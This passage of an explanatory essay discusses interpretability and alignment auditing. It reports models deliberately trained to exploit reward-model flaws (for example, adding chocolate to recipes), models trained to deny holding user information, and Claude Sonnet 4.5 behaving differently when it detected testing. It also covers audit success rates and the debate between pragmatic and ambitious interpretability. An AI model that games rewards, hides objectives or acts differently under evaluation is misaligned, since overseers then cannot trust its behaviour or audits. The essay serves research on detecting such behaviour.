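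Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce similar artefacts, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate to test against stated alternatives. The advice is good, but the usual correction for multiple tests would not be enough. The salmon's apparent brain activity was only noise, whereas a feature in a transformer with random weights really responds to "dog", and more data would confirm it. The mistake is concluding that the network learned the feature, so researchers have to compare the trained network with a random one.

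### Hiding an objective for others to find

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test closer to the problem that safety researchers care about. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Marks's group had first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited other flaws that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

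Three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the model's training data. The team that failed could only converse with the model. This shows that greater access can help, but not how much access to the model's activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

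Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Anthropic later built automated investigators that could repeat the audit many times. A single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining several investigators' findings raised this to 42%.

Other researchers have compared tools on a wider range of secrets. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use information, such as the user's sex, but deny having it. In most of their tests, the best way to extract the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. This requires no access to activations, though tools that read activations also helped in some cases. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the comparison to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its automated investigator did best with tools that only generated prompts and examined the replies, and some tools that had looked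 promising when tested separately did not help it.

Barez and colleagues describe the Anthropic audit as a stand-in for detecting a hidden goal that arises naturally. It is a much better stand-in than a network that counts x's, but someone still chose the objective and the training that produced it. That training may have left clearer traces than ordinary training would, and a search of ordinary training data may find no documents describing the objective. The results for different tools may also change if future models learn to resist questioning better.

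### Useful tools or complete explanations

Results like these have led researchers to disagree about what interpretability should aim for. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work and heavy investment in the mechanistic programme have produced little of practical use, and that large models are probably too complex to reduce to a short account of mechanisms. They compare these models with systems such as the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns without following every molecule. They prefer a top-down approach, which Hendrycks had helped to develop, in which researchers find how a model represents a concept such as honesty across many neurons and adjust that representation.

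Modular addition shows that a trained network can have a short explanation, but this only partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity. The explanation is short because modular addition has a short algorithm, whereas a language model has to store a huge number of facts, and no summary can replace them all. It might still be possible to explain briefly how the model looks them up, so the argument counts more against a complete description than against an account of one behaviour. Working from the top down doesn't avoid the difficulties of testing either, because a direction for honesty needs the same controls as a probe for deception.

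Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has also moved away from complete explanations. In March 2025 his team at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features detected harmful requests less well than ordinary linear probes, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year Nanda and colleagues proposed what they called a pragmatic vision. Barez and colleagues summarise it as saying that researchers should choose tasks on today's models that stand in for future safety problems, measure progress on those tasks, and use whatever method works best, even one that ignores the model's internals.

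Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They did not need to explain how the model recognised a test. The pragmatic approach would also have exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests sooner, because it requires comparing a new tool with a simple alternative.

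Its weakness, which Lazebnik's repairers shared, is that a tool can work for reasons its users don't understand and then fail without warning when conditions change. Nanda and colleagues can reply that no one has a complete explanation of any large model, and that a tool that works on many varied tasks is at least likely to work on similar ones.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim. According to Barez and colleagues, its supporters think that only a full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception in future systems. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of full understanding. He proposes starting with loose standards, improving the methods until they meet them, and then making the standards stricter. Two of his example standards are whether people can use a feature's description to predict when it will be active, and whether a circuit is both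 necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Some researchers are trying to make the task easier by training networks with few connections, so that their circuits are simpler.

Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work for immediate safety measures and ambitious work for long-term guarantees that a model does not behave harmfully. They say that the ambitious programme's results come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not carry over to the largest models. Their comparison rates the ambitious approach as highly robust to deception, but that rating would apply only if researchers had a complete explanation.

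The disagreement matters most when an audit finds nothing. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and auditors never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 0.6% when the auditors would find such an objective 95% of the time, but only to about 9% when they would find it 13% of the time, as a single automated investigator did. Better tools can make a clean audit quite reassuring without explaining the whole model, provided that auditors find natural objectives about as often as implanted ones. Someone who doubts that they do has good reason to want a complete explanation, although the circuit identified for choosing a name in GPT-2 small is still not a complete explanation.
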